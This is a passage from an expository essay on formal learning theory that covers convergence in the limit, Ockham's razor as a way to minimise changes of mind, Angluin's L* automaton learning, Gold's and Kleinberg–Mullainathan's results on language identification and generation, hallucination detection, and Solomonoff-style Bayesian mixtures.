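Background assumptions can change this, as in this example adapted from the encyclopedia's case about swans. Suppose we know that one of the two raven colours turns up only finitely often. The negation is then "only finitely many ravens are black", which also breaks up into refutable claims, so the question becomes decidable in the limit. One successful rule switches answers only when more than 70% of the birds so far have the other colour. A seeker that kept its hypothesis until the data contradicted it could fail,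 because it could treat every white raven as one more exception.

Strengthening the hypothesis can also help. In an example from *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026), Bob watches whether Alice's account holds enough collateral. He can't decide in the limit whether it will eventually have enough permanently. But for any fixed k, he can decide in the limit whether it will do so after at most k shortfalls. If the account starts with enough, he needs at most 2k + 1 changes of mind.

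So far the seeker has had one question to answer, but Kelly and Glymour (1989), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, consider seekers that try to find the complete truth in some language. Such a seeker might converge to the whole truth by a single time, or it might settle each sentence at its own time. In the second case, it might hold some false belief at every stage of inquiry, even though it eventually corrects each one. Kelly and Glymour find that a richer hypothesis language makes convergence harder.

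### When the counterexample stays hidden

We have assumed that if some raven isn't black, the seeker will eventually see one. Lin calls this version of the question the easy raven problem. The hard raven problem adds one more world, in which every raven the seeker ever observes is black but some unobserved raven is not. A seeker would observe the same things in this world as in the world where all ravens are black, so no seeker can be right in both.

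One solution is to require less than the truth. Schulte lets the inquirer choose what makes a hypothesis correct, so a hypothesis can count as correct if it fits everything anyone will ever observe. "All ravens are black" is then correct in both worlds, and the bold seeker succeeds everywhere. But an inquirer who wanted to know about all ravens still doesn't know whether the hidden ones are black.

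Lin proposes that we keep the question and "strive for the highest achievable" form of convergence. He ranks three forms, from highest to lowest: getting exactly the right answer, having a high chance of getting exactly the right answer, and having a high chance of getting close. The highest is attainable for the easy raven problem but not for "is the coin fair?", because the same infinite sequence of heads and tails could come from a fair coin or a biased one. The best we can have for that question is a high chance of the exact answer. Even this is unattainable for "what is the coin's chance of heads?" There are only countably many finite sequences of tosses, so a seeker can name only countably many of the possible biases and will never name the others. The best we can have is a high chance of getting close.

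In the hard raven problem, judging seekers by how many worlds they succeed in gives a tie between the bold seeker and a stubborn seeker that always answers "not all ravens are black". The bold seeker fails only in the world with the hidden raven, and the stubborn seeker fails only in the world where all ravens are black.

One of the weaker criteria Lin mentions is convergence in almost all worlds, in a topological sense of "almost all", and an idea of this kind can break the tie. The world with the hidden raven resembles the many worlds where a white raven turns up very late. The same answer is true in those worlds, and the bold seeker finds it in all of them. The answer that all ravens are black is true in only one world, and the stubborn seeker fails there, so it can never recognise when that answer is true. This seems a good reason to prefer the bold seeker, but it doesn't make a hidden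 white raven any less probable.

There may also be no single "highest" criterion. Lin's three forms have a clear order, but uniform guarantees, faster convergence and success in more worlds are also improvements, and a seeker may have to give up one to get another. The designer then has to decide which matters most.

### What a good approximation approximates

For a coin, the obvious measure of closeness to the truth is the distance between the estimated and true chances of heads. With richer hypotheses, we might want at least three things, and a system can achieve some of them without the others.

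We might want predictions that are nearly as good as possible. In Lin's treatment of classification, a seeker learns from examples to sort objects into two categories. Its loss is its error rate minus the lowest error rate among the candidate rules. A seeker that chooses the best candidate therefore has a loss of zero, even if that rule is wrong 30% of the time.

Good predictions can also come from a false structure. Suppose there is a storm on 20% of days, and a barometer's needle falls on 90% of stormy days and 5% of calm ones. A seeker believes that the falling needle causes storms. It correctly expects a storm on about 82% of days when the needle falls and 3% of days when it doesn't, so its forecasts are as good as anyone's with the same instrument. But they are only reliable while the seeker just observes. If it holds the needle up to prevent storms, it will expect them on 3% of days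 and get them on 20%.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they try to infer how the mind divides into modules. According to the encyclopedia, Clark Glymour argued that no amount of evidence about stimuli and responses could distinguish some possible arrangements from one another. Jeffrey Bub showed that this evidence would be enough under certain restrictive assumptions about how the modules connect.

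Conversely, a nearly correct structure can predict badly. Suppose key a cycles the box through its three states, and only state 3 lights the lamp. A seeker has the whole diagram right except that it thinks pressing a in state 3 keeps the machine there. If it keeps pressing a, it will expect the lamp to stay on once lit, and it will be wrong about two thirds of the later readings.

We might want a theory that is near the truth as a whole. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is nearer the truth than another if it keeps all the other's true consequences, adds no false ones, and has either more true consequences or fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is nearer the truth than another false theory.

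Counting mistakes does no better by itself, because the count depends on the language. In an example of Miller's, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One person says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Another says it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Suppose we instead describe the weather by temperature and two new terms: "Minnesotan", which means either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan", which means either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first person now has all three wrong, and the second has only the temperature wrong. A designer who wants a theorem about nearness to the truth therefore has to specify a measure of distance and defend it.

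### What convergence allows a seeker to believe today

Philosophers, including Wesley Salmon in 1991, have long complained that convergence in the limit is compatible with believing anything in the short run. The seeker that ignored its first hundred ravens was still reliable, and would have been even if it had ignored the first million. Every actual inquiry is finite, so we could never observe anyone violating the criterion.

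Learning theorists usually reply that a seeker can have other aims. One is stability, because changing theories has drawbacks. Thomas Kuhn, for example, pointed to the need to retrain scientists. We can therefore look for reliable seekers that change their minds as few times as possible in the worst case.

For the ravens, the bold seeker changes its mind at most once. A contrary seeker says that some raven is white when it has seen only black ones. If the ravens stay black, it must eventually switch to "all ravens are black", or it would never be right in the world where they all are. A white raven could then turn up and force a second change. So if we want as few changes as possible, the seeker may not say "some raven is white" after seeing only black ones. This requirement does constrain what it may believe today.

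Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, applies the same reasoning to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Call an emerald grue(t) if it is green and examined before time t, or blue and not examined before t. If every emerald examined so far has been green, the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue(t)" for any later t. If every t is possible, a seeker that predicts green changes its mind at most once, while one that predicts a later switch to blue may have to change twice. The argument also works in a language that has "grue" as a basic word, because it depends only on which observations rule out which hypotheses.

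This leads to a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Learning theorists rank hypotheses by first removing those that observations could verify, then those that observations could verify once the first group is gone, and so on. The later a hypothesis is removed, the simpler it is. By this ranking, "all ravens are black" is simpler than "some raven is white", and "all emeralds are green" is simpler than every grue hypothesis. When there is a finite bound on changes of mind, according to the encyclopedia, a reliable seeker achieves the best bound if and only if it follows two rules. It gives an answer only when that answer is the single simplest one consistent with the data, and it drops the answer only when the data refute it. This result doesn't require the simplest answer to be the most likely, so it doesn't assume that the world is simple.

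The reply still allows a seeker to give no answer for as long as it likes, provided it eventually gives one. The encyclopedia says that the demand for stability leaves only one method, but its own theorem allows a seeker to stay silent through a million black ravens. Schulte therefore also requires that no other reliable method be at least as fast in every world and faster in some. In the emerald problem, only the seeker that predicts green from the start meets the requirements of both stability and speed.

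But speed and stability can conflict. Suppose we know that all emeralds are green or all are grue(t), and t is twenty years away. A seeker that gives no answer for twenty years never has to change its answer, while a fast one must guess and may have to change. If we allow every switching time up to some last time m and put speed first, two seekers remain, one that predicts green and one that predicts emeralds will turn blue at time m. So the case for predicting green depends on which hypotheses the designer included.

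In some problems, there is no finite bound on how many times a reliable seeker may change its mind. Kelly's "Hypergrue" problem, for example, allows t further changes of colour if the first one comes at time t. A seeker can still find the right answer in the limit, but the worst-case number of changes is unbounded for every reliable seeker, so it can't be used to choose between them.

It is also doubtful that every change of mind is bad, since we want a seeker to replace false beliefs with true ones. Konstantin Genin and Kelly count only changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. This standard is easier to justify, and it still rules out the contrary seeker in the raven problem. But because it doesn't count changes from one falsehood to another, it allows a seeker studying emeralds to predict one switch to blue after another, as long as the seeker eventually settles on "all emeralds are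 green" when that is true.

In statistical problems the data may never strictly refute a hypothesis, so Genin looks instead at the chance that a method gives the right answer. That chance can fall as the sample grows. In the encyclopedia's example, a method has a 90% chance of recognising an effective vaccine in a trial of 1,000 patients but only an 80% chance in a trial of 1,500. Some commonly used tests have this defect. Genin showed that many problems have methods that keep every such fall below a threshold chosen in advance.

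## Proving that a seeker settles on the true hypothesis

One short proof of convergence in the limit covers a wide range of problems. The designer lists the hypotheses. The seeker announces the first one that agrees with all the data so far, keeps it until an observation contradicts it, and then moves to the next one that agrees with everything observed. Gold called this method identification by enumeration.

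### Working down a list

Suppose the true hypothesis is number k on the list. The seeker never moves past it, because true data never contradict it. Only k − 1 hypotheses come earlier, so the seeker changes its mind at most k − 1 times and then holds one hypothesis for good. If the data eventually contradict every false hypothesis before number k, the seeker settles on the true one.

The proof assumes that the truth is on the list and that the seeker can check in finite time whether a hypothesis agrees with the data. The list can be infinite. For example, a designer can list every machine with one state, then every machine with two, and so on, and the true machine will appear somewhere on this list however many states it has. A hidden counter can delay the seeker but can't stop it from settling on the true machine. But because the seeker doesn't know k, it never knows whether it has changed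 its mind for the last time.

The assumption about false hypotheses fails most often. For example, in the box where the first press is final, whether it is *a* or *b*, a seeker that presses *a* first may settle permanently on a diagram that is wrong about *b*.

For the box with at most three states, the list has 5,832 diagrams, so the seeker changes its mind at most 5,831 times. This bound is loose, because an observation that contradicts one diagram also contradicts every other diagram with the same behaviour. The diagrams have only 1,054 distinct behaviours, so there can be at most 1,053 changes. Some other classes of 5,832 worlds do reach 5,831 changes. Suppose that in world i the lamp lights only at reading i. If the last world on the list is the true one, each of the first 5,831 readings eliminates exactly one hypothesis, and the seeker changes its mind every time.

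A seeker that only has to predict the lamp can do much better by taking a vote. Before each reading, it works out whether the lamp will be on according to each diagram that fits the data so far, and it goes with the majority. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining diagrams were wrong too, and the seeker deletes them. After m mistakes, at most 5,832/2ᵐ diagrams remain. The true diagram always remains, so 2ᵐ can't exceed 5,832. Since 2¹² = 4,096 and 2¹³ = 8,192, the seeker makes at most 12 mistakes. If each of the 1,054 behaviours gets one vote instead, the limit is 10.

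The bound holds whichever keys anyone presses, and it grows slowly. For twenty states it is only 192 mistakes, although there are more than 10⁵⁸ diagrams, too many for any computer to count their votes. However, a seeker can predict well without learning much about the box. If someone only presses b, the voter will soon stop making mistakes but will not have learned what a does.

### Learning by experiment

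A seeker that chooses its own key presses can find the whole machine without going through the list. The computer scientist Dana Angluin gave an efficient method, called L*, in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). Her seeker can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the seeker names a sequence of presses and asks whether the lamp is on at the end. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence of presses for which the proposed machine gives the wrong lamp reading. If the box has a reset key, the seeker can answer membership queries itself, but it still needs somebody who knows the truth to answer equivalence queries.

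In one example, pressing a cycles the box through states 1, 2 and 3, pressing b does nothing, and the lamp is on only in state 3. The seeker first tries no presses, then a, then b. The lamp is off each time, so the seeker proposes a one-state machine whose lamp is always off. The teacher returns the counterexample aa.

The seeker now adds a and aa to its table and tries each key after them. The lamp is off both after no presses and after a, so they count as the same state in the table. But pressing a next leaves the lamp off in the first case and turns it on in the second. Because of this conflict, the seeker adds a column for what the lamp does after one further a.

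| Presses since reset | Lamp now | Lamp after one further a |
|---|---|---|
| none | off | off |
| a | off | on |
| aa | on | off |
| b | off | off |
| ab | off | on |
| aaa | off | off |
| aab | on | off |

The table has three distinct rows, and the seeker treats each as a state. The row for aaa matches the row for no presses, so a third press of a returns the machine to its start state. The rows for b, ab and aab match those for no presses, a and aa respectively, so pressing b never changes the state. The seeker proposes this machine and the teacher confirms it, for a total of eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries.

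In a larger box, pressing a key may produce a row that matches none of the states found so far. The seeker then adds a new state, as in the version of the algorithm in the course notes *Learning Automata* (2024).

The method always finishes because two sequences with different rows must lead to different states of the box. A box with n distinguishable states can therefore produce at most n different rows. Each counterexample makes the seeker find at least one new row, so it makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw give the total work as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

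The same notes explain why Angluin needed the teacher. Membership queries alone can never identify the machine in the box, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers. Equivalence queries alone would be enough, since the seeker could propose every machine in turn, but this is identification by enumeration again, which can take far too long.

A known bound on the number of states can replace the teacher, but learning without a teacher sometimes takes far more work, as with the twenty-press combination lock described earlier. With a teacher, the seeker only has to propose "always off", and the teacher gives the combination as a counterexample.

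### When the box has no reset key

L* also needs to return to the starting state before each experiment. Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, removed this requirement by using homing sequences. A homing sequence is a fixed series of presses whose lamp readings determine which state the machine ends in, whatever state it started in.

In the box that cycles, a single press of a is a homing sequence if the seeker looks at the lamp before and after. Off then off means that the box is now in state 2, off then on means state 3, and on then off means state 1. The seeker doesn't choose which result it gets, but the box is in the same state every time a given result occurs, so the seeker can keep a separate L* table for each result and continue the matching one.

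The seeker has to discover a homing sequence. Suppose it starts by assuming that the current lamp reading identifies the state. It sees the lamp off, presses a, and the lamp stays off. Later it sees the lamp off, presses a, and the lamp comes on. The reading "off" must cover at least two states, and pressing a separates them, so the seeker adds a to its sequence. Each such correction splits a group of starting states that had looked alike, so n − 1 corrections are enough, by the same kind of counting as in Moore's proof.

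The seeker can use a homing sequence to work out which state the machine is in, but not to return the machine to a state it can no longer reach. To learn the whole machine, the seeker must be able to reach every state from every other.

The seeker still needs counterexamples from a teacher. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* replaces the teacher with a long random walk, in which the seeker presses keys at random. If the walk passes through every state, the rest of the procedure ends with a correct machine. This works well when random presses soon reach every state. But if a lock needs twenty correct presses in a row and a wrong press sends it back to its start, a random walk takes about two million presses on average to open it.

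### Learning from examples that are all correct

With the box, a wrong prediction about the lamp shows the seeker that its hypothesis is false. A child who hears only grammatical sentences gets no such correction if the child's grammar allows too much, because every sentence the child hears will still fit it.

Gold studied this problem in 1967. He defined a language as a set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. The seeker receives strings from an unknown language in some order, possibly with repeats, and every string in the language appears at least once. After each string, the seeker guesses a language. Gold proved that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no seeker can identify all the languages in it in the limit.

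For example, let s₁ be "the dog barked", s₂ "the old dog barked", s₃ "the old, old dog barked", and so on. Suppose the infinite language consists of exactly these sentences. An adversary who wants to defeat the seeker can choose the data as follows.

1. Show s₁ over and over. These are correct data for the language that contains only s₁, so a reliable seeker must eventually guess that language.
2. As soon as it does, show s₂ over and over until the seeker guesses the language that contains only s₁ and s₂.
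3. Then show s₃ over and over until it guesses the language of the first three sentences, and continue in the same way.

If the seeker never makes the guess needed to complete some step, the adversary keeps repeating the same sentence. The data are then correct for a finite language that the seeker fails to identify. Otherwise the adversary completes every step, and the data contain every sentence of the infinite language. The seeker has then guessed a new finite language at every step, so it never settles on the infinite one.

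Either part of the class would be easy to identify by itself. A seeker that always guesses that the language consists of exactly the sentences seen so far identifies every finite language, and one that always guesses the infinite language identifies that language. Identification by enumeration fails on the combined class because only finitely many languages come before the infinite language on the list, so infinitely many of its finite subsets come after it. The seeker can never reach these subsets, because their sentences never contradict the infinite language.

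Gold also showed how much labels help. If the data eventually include every string, each labelled as belonging to the language or not, every false hypothesis conflicts with some labelled string. Identification by enumeration therefore works for any list of languages whose membership the seeker can check.

In 1980 Angluin found exactly which lists of languages a seeker can identify from positive examples alone. Each language L on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings such that no other language on the list both contains the tell-tale and lies inside L. If the seeker has to be a computer program, a program must also be able to list the tell-tales.

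The seeker guesses the first language on the list that contains all the data so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared. A language listed before the true one that contains it and more never passes this test, because its tell-tale could appear only if the true language contained it, and by definition no smaller language in the class does. An earlier language that leaves out some true string fails once that string appears. Gold's infinite language has no tell-tale, since every finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class.

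The problem arises even when every language is infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use sets of evenly spaced integers, some with a smallest member and some that continue in both directions. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits the smaller hypothesis that contains only the integers from its smallest member upwards. An adversary can repeatedly let a seeker guess a starting point and then show it a smaller number.

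### Producing new sentences without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan set a weaker goal than identification. After each example, the seeker must output one string that the adversary hasn't shown yet, and from some point on every output must belong to the true language. The seeker gets no feedback on its outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning every collection whose languages can be arranged in a finite or infinite list.

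The evenly spaced integers show why this can be easier. Every set in the class that contains 7 and 10 also contains 13, 16, 19 and so on. A seeker that has seen 7 and 10 can therefore output these later numbers forever without learning where the set starts or whether its spacing is 3 or 1.

In a harder version, the adversary may add any finite number of stray integers to the set. Now 7 and 10 might both be strays, so the seeker can't be certain of any further number. It can still take the two largest numbers seen so far and add their difference to the larger one. After a finite time the adversary has shown all the strays, and the two largest numbers both come from the regular part. From then on every output is correct, though the seeker never knows it has reached this point.

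The general algorithm depends on what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A language on the list is critical if it contains all the data so far and is a subset of every earlier language that also contains the data. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because only finitely many languages come before it, and each one that lacks some string of the true language is ruled out once that string appears. The earlier languages that remain must contain the whole true language. Any critical language later on the list must be a subset of the true one.

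At step t, the seeker picks the last critical language among the first t and outputs a new string from it. Once t is large enough, that language is the true language or a subset of it, so the output is correct. No program can check directly whether one infinite language is a subset of another, so the computable version compares the languages on a finite set of strings, which it enlarges as it goes.

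For a finite collection, a known number of different examples is enough for generation. Let m be the largest number of strings shared by any group of languages in the collection that has only finitely many strings in common. After m + 1 different examples, the languages that still fit share at least m + 1 strings, so they must share infinitely many. The seeker can safely output any of these that it has not yet seen. No fixed number of examples is enough for identification, even with only the two languages "all strings" and "all strings of even length", because the first string of odd length may come arbitrarily late. For generation, the seeker can output new strings of even length from the start, since they belong to both languages.

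The algorithm gives up coverage for safety, since it may keep moving to smaller languages and so output less and less of the true one. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed that covering the whole language is as hard as identifying it.

### Detecting false output

Large language models often produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could detect that a model hallucinates. They treat the true statements as an unknown language K and the model's possible outputs as a set G. The detector receives the members of K one after another and can check whether any given string belongs to G. It must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether all of G lies inside K.

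They prove that a detector exists for a countable collection of languages exactly when a seeker can identify every language in the collection from positive examples. One direction is simple, because a detector can take an identifier's current guess for K and check a growing list of strings for any that are in G but not in the guess.

For the other direction, suppose we have a detector and want to identify K. We can run it on every language on the list, as if each one were a model's output. The detector eventually flags any language larger than K as hallucinating, and the data eventually contradict any language that leaves out a string in K. The first language on the list that passes both tests is therefore eventually K.

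Karbasi and colleagues prove that, with labelled errors, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports no hallucination until it receives a string in G that is labelled false, and then it reports one. If G contains a false string, that string eventually appears with its label, so the detector doesn't need to identify K.

One of the paper's examples is wrong. Karbasi and colleagues claim that no detector exists for the collection of languages made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But a seeker can identify every one of these languages by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, since the smallest positive multiple of i is i. Their own theorem then implies that a detector exists. The error does not affect the theorem, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's evenly spaced integers would have been a correct example.

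Karbasi and colleagues take the second result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is rather weak, because the proof requires that every false string eventually be labeled, and human raters label only a tiny fraction of them. The verdict also applies to the model as a whole, while users mostly want to know whether a particular answer is false. A model fails if G contains a single false string, and a model that samples its words according to their probabilities can occasionally produce almost any string.

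### Allowing errors that become rare

Two papers from 2026 study generators that never stop making errors. One of them, *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026), requires only that the share of errors in the output go to zero, and also lets the adversary permanently withhold part of the language. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei had already found a generator that makes only finitely many errors and covers at least half as much of the language as the adversary reveals. No generator of this kind can guarantee more, because strings the adversary shows first no longer count as new.

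The generator of Strauss and colleagues avoids risking a false string in most rounds. In rare exploration rounds, such as rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, true or false. It therefore eventually outputs every true string that the adversary withholds. If the adversary reveals 10% of the language, the guaranteed coverage rises from 5% to 90%. If the adversary reveals 80%, the guarantee falls from 40% to about 27%. The old and new guarantees are equal when the adversary reveals two thirds.

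Coverage counts every string the generator ever outputs, however late, so 90% is a weaker result than it seems. When the generator explores only in rounds numbered by powers of two, it explores just 19 times in its first million rounds.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, consider collections of languages too large to arrange in a list. In one, the strings sit on a tree that branches in two at every node. The top node holds one string, each node on the next level holds two, each node on the level after that holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path downwards.

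When the adversary shows one string from a node, the seeker can safely output that node's other strings. It risks an error only when the adversary has just shown a node's last string. After 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 examples, this can have happened at most 100 times, so at most 2% of the outputs are wrong, and the share keeps falling towards zero. But the adversary can force an error at every node by continuing down the branch that the seeker didn't choose, so no generator can stop making errors altogether.

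Panigrahi and colleagues also construct, for every error rate above zero, a collection for which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower one. The most extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary always shows a number larger than any that either side has named, so the generator is never right.

These results probably matter more for the theory than for actual language models. There are only countably many computer programs, so only countably many languages can be recognised by a program. Any uncountable collection of languages therefore contains some that no program can recognise.

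### Idealised languages and actual language models

All these theorems assume that each string is either in the language or not, and nearly all assume that the examples are correct. Real training text contains errors, and many statements are vague or partly true. The theorems also put no limit on memory or computing time, and most set no deadline for success. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm searches an explicit list of languages, while a language model adjusts numerical weights to predict text, so their theorem doesn't show that training a language model will succeed.

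Karbasi and colleagues argue that such simplifications strengthen their negative result, since a detector that fails under ideal conditions should do no better in practice. That argument is reasonable for the assumptions of clean data and unlimited computation. But the negative result also depends on requiring the detector to succeed for every language in the collection and any order of the data. It shows that each detector fails in some case, which may be nothing like the cases that arise in practice.

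These models also don't require a generator to keep to a given subject. One that outputs "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and so on forever would meet Kleinberg and Mullainathan's criterion if those strings belonged to the true language. They extend their theorem to prompts, which the output has to continue, but only when the prompt has arbitrarily long correct continuations in every language on the list. A question with one short answer doesn't meet this condition.

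Kleinberg and Mullainathan ignore how often each string occurs because they want to show that generation is possible without any statistical regularity. They agree that practical systems should exploit such regularities when they exist.

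## Proving that a probabilistic seeker's predictions converge

A seeker that works down a list needs data that contradict the false hypotheses. If the observations are partly random, the data may never contradict them. For example, if the lamp in the box occasionally gives a wrong reading, every diagram remains possible forever. The seeker can still shift its confidence towards the hypotheses that predict best, and the standard way to do this is with a Bayesian mixture.

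### Why a mixture predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis

Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be a finite or infinite list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every finite sequence of observations. The designer gives each hypothesis a positive weight, and the weights w₁, w₂, … sum to one. The mixture gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

The seeker predicts the next observation by dividing the mixture's probability for the sequence with that observation added by its probability for the sequence so far. The result equals the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For example, the ornithologist who gave "every raven is black" a prior of 0.1 and the coin hypothesis 0.9 expects the first raven to be black with probability 0.55. After five black ravens, her posterior for "every raven is black" is 0.78, and she expects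 the sixth to be black with probability 0.89.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every hypothesis i and every sequence x.

This property is dominance, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses it to bound the seeker's regret under logarithmic loss. If the seeker gave probability p to what then happened, its log loss is −log p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three, and certainty in the right outcome costs nothing. The probabilities of successive observations multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the log losses add up to −log ξ(x). The seeker's regret relative to hypothesis i is therefore

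log (μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ −log wᵢ.

The bound holds for every sequence, however long it is and whatever produced it.

With equal weights on the 5,832 diagrams, the regret is at most log₂ 5,832, or about 12.5 bits. The true diagram gives every reading a probability of 1 and loses nothing, so the seeker's total loss is also at most 12.5 bits. The seeker loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual reading a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 12 times. A seeker that goes with the majority of the diagrams has the same limit on mistakes.

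The weights of diagrams with the same behaviour add together. If the lamp stays off forever, 1,188 of the 5,832 diagrams predict correctly, so the seeker loses at most log₂(5,832/1,188), or about 2.3 bits. A seeker that put equal weights on the 1,054 distinct behaviours instead could lose up to about 10 bits in the same box.

### Convergence without a date

Now suppose that each lamp reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the seeker knows this. The true diagram then gives "on" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 at each reading. Call the true probability p and the seeker's probability q. On average, the seeker's extra log loss at that reading is

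p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)²,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the inequality is a case of Pinsker's inequality. By dominance, the expected extra losses add up to at most ln 5,832, or about 8.67. The expected sum of the squared prediction errors, (p − q)², is therefore at most half of that, or about 4.34.

The same argument works for any mixture that predicts a sequence of two-valued observations. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the expected sum of squared errors is at most −½ ln w, which is finite. The sum itself is therefore finite with probability 1, and when it is finite, the squared errors must shrink to zero. So whichever hypothesis in the class is true, the seeker's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This probability is the one given by the true hypothesis, so the guarantee holds in every world in the class. Sterkenburg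 derives this convergence result from dominance and a more general theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962.

The bound of 4.34 limits the total squared error but not when the errors occur. An error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the seeker makes at most about 434 such errors on average, but they needn't be at the first 434 readings. Suppose somebody presses b a million times, and the readings are what we would expect from a lamp that stays off. The seeker still knows nothing about where key a leads, and it gives "on" a probability of roughly 30% when somebody finally presses a. If a lights the lamp, the correct figure is 90%, so the squared error at that reading is about 0.36. We can't set a date by which such errors will have ended for every sequence of presses, because somebody could always wait until after that date to press a.

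In other problems, a program can calculate how fast the predictions converge. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) identifies when computable rates exist for a general class of Bayesian convergence theorems. It also describes the individual sequences on which convergence occurs, whereas the usual theorem shows only that the exceptions have probability zero.

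### Every computable hypothesis at once

A probability measure is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any finite sequence as accurately as we like. There are only countably many programs, so we can give every computable measure a positive weight. The resulting mixture's predictions converge whenever a computable measure generates the data. This includes every sequence that a program can print, such as the binary digits of π, because the measure that gives such a sequence probability 1 is computable.

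To conclude from this that the mixture will succeed in the actual world, we have to assume that nature is computable. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature was not under the same computing restrictions as statisticians. Sterkenburg therefore considers a second claim, which compares the mixture with rival methods. Any method that people can program is computable, so it corresponds to a measure in the mixture, and on any data the mixture's total log loss exceeds that method's by at most a constant. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way. He granted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can.

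No program can compute the mixture itself. Putnam argued in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Given any program that outputs a probability for the next observation, a second program can run the first and always choose an outcome to which the first gave a probability of at most one half. (If the second program can only approximate the probabilities, it can choose an outcome with a probability below 0.6, and the argument still works.) The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program loses about a bit or more on every observation and never learns the pattern.

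For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next raven a probability of (b + 1)/(n + 2) of being black, if b of the first n were black. Suppose the adversary always shows the less probable color, and white when the two are tied. The first probability of black is 1/2, so the adversary shows a white raven. The next is 1/3, so the adversary shows a black one. The next two are 1/2 and 2/5, so the adversary shows white and then black again. The ravens alternate forever, and Laplace's rule keeps giving probabilities close to 1/2, although the pattern is easy to notice.

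If the mixture over all computable measures were computable, we could construct a computable sequence on which its predictions fail. But its predictions would also have to converge on that sequence, because the sequence is computable. This contradiction shows that the mixture is not computable. The obstacle is that no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else.

### Solomonoff and Levin's larger class

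Solomonoff included the mixture over computable measures in his 1964 paper and noted that the mixture was not computable. He also proposed other schemes, which Leonid Levin made mathematically precise around 1970. Their approach enlarges the class of hypotheses until a program can list it.

Suppose a machine reads random bits from a fair coin and prints bits as it goes. Let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. The machine might print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the two possible extensions, x0 and x1, can add up to less than ν(x). This makes ν a semi-measure. A program can estimate ν(x) by running the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that have already produced x. These estimates rise towards ν(x), though we never know how close they are. A function that a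 program can approximate from below in this way is called semi-computable.

A program can list all these machines because it doesn't need to exclude the ones that stop printing. A universal machine reads a code for any machine on the list and imitates it, so its semi-measure is a mixture of all the others. This mixture belongs to the class it mixes, unlike the mixture over computable measures. An input of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which gives a simple regret bound. If some 100-bit program prints the digits of π, the universal semi-measure loses at most 100 bits on them, however many digits there are.

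However, even these predictions are not semi-computable, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved in 2015. A prediction is the ratio of two semi-measure values, and as our estimates of both values rise, the ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg gives a short proof by contradiction, which starts by supposing that a program could approximate the predictions from below.

1. Show the predictor ones until some estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds one half, and then show a 0.
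2. Show ones again until an estimate exceeds one half, show another 0, and continue in the same way.

Each wait for a 0 must end, because if the 1s continued forever, the sequence would be computable and the predictor would have to learn it. The complete sequence is also computable, but the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half just before each 0, so its predictions never converge.

A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but we can't tell at any stage whether the current estimate is too high or too low. To get an actual prediction, we have to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg points out that allowing all predictors that programs can approximate in this weaker sense doesn't avoid the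 problem, because a version of the same argument applies to the larger class.

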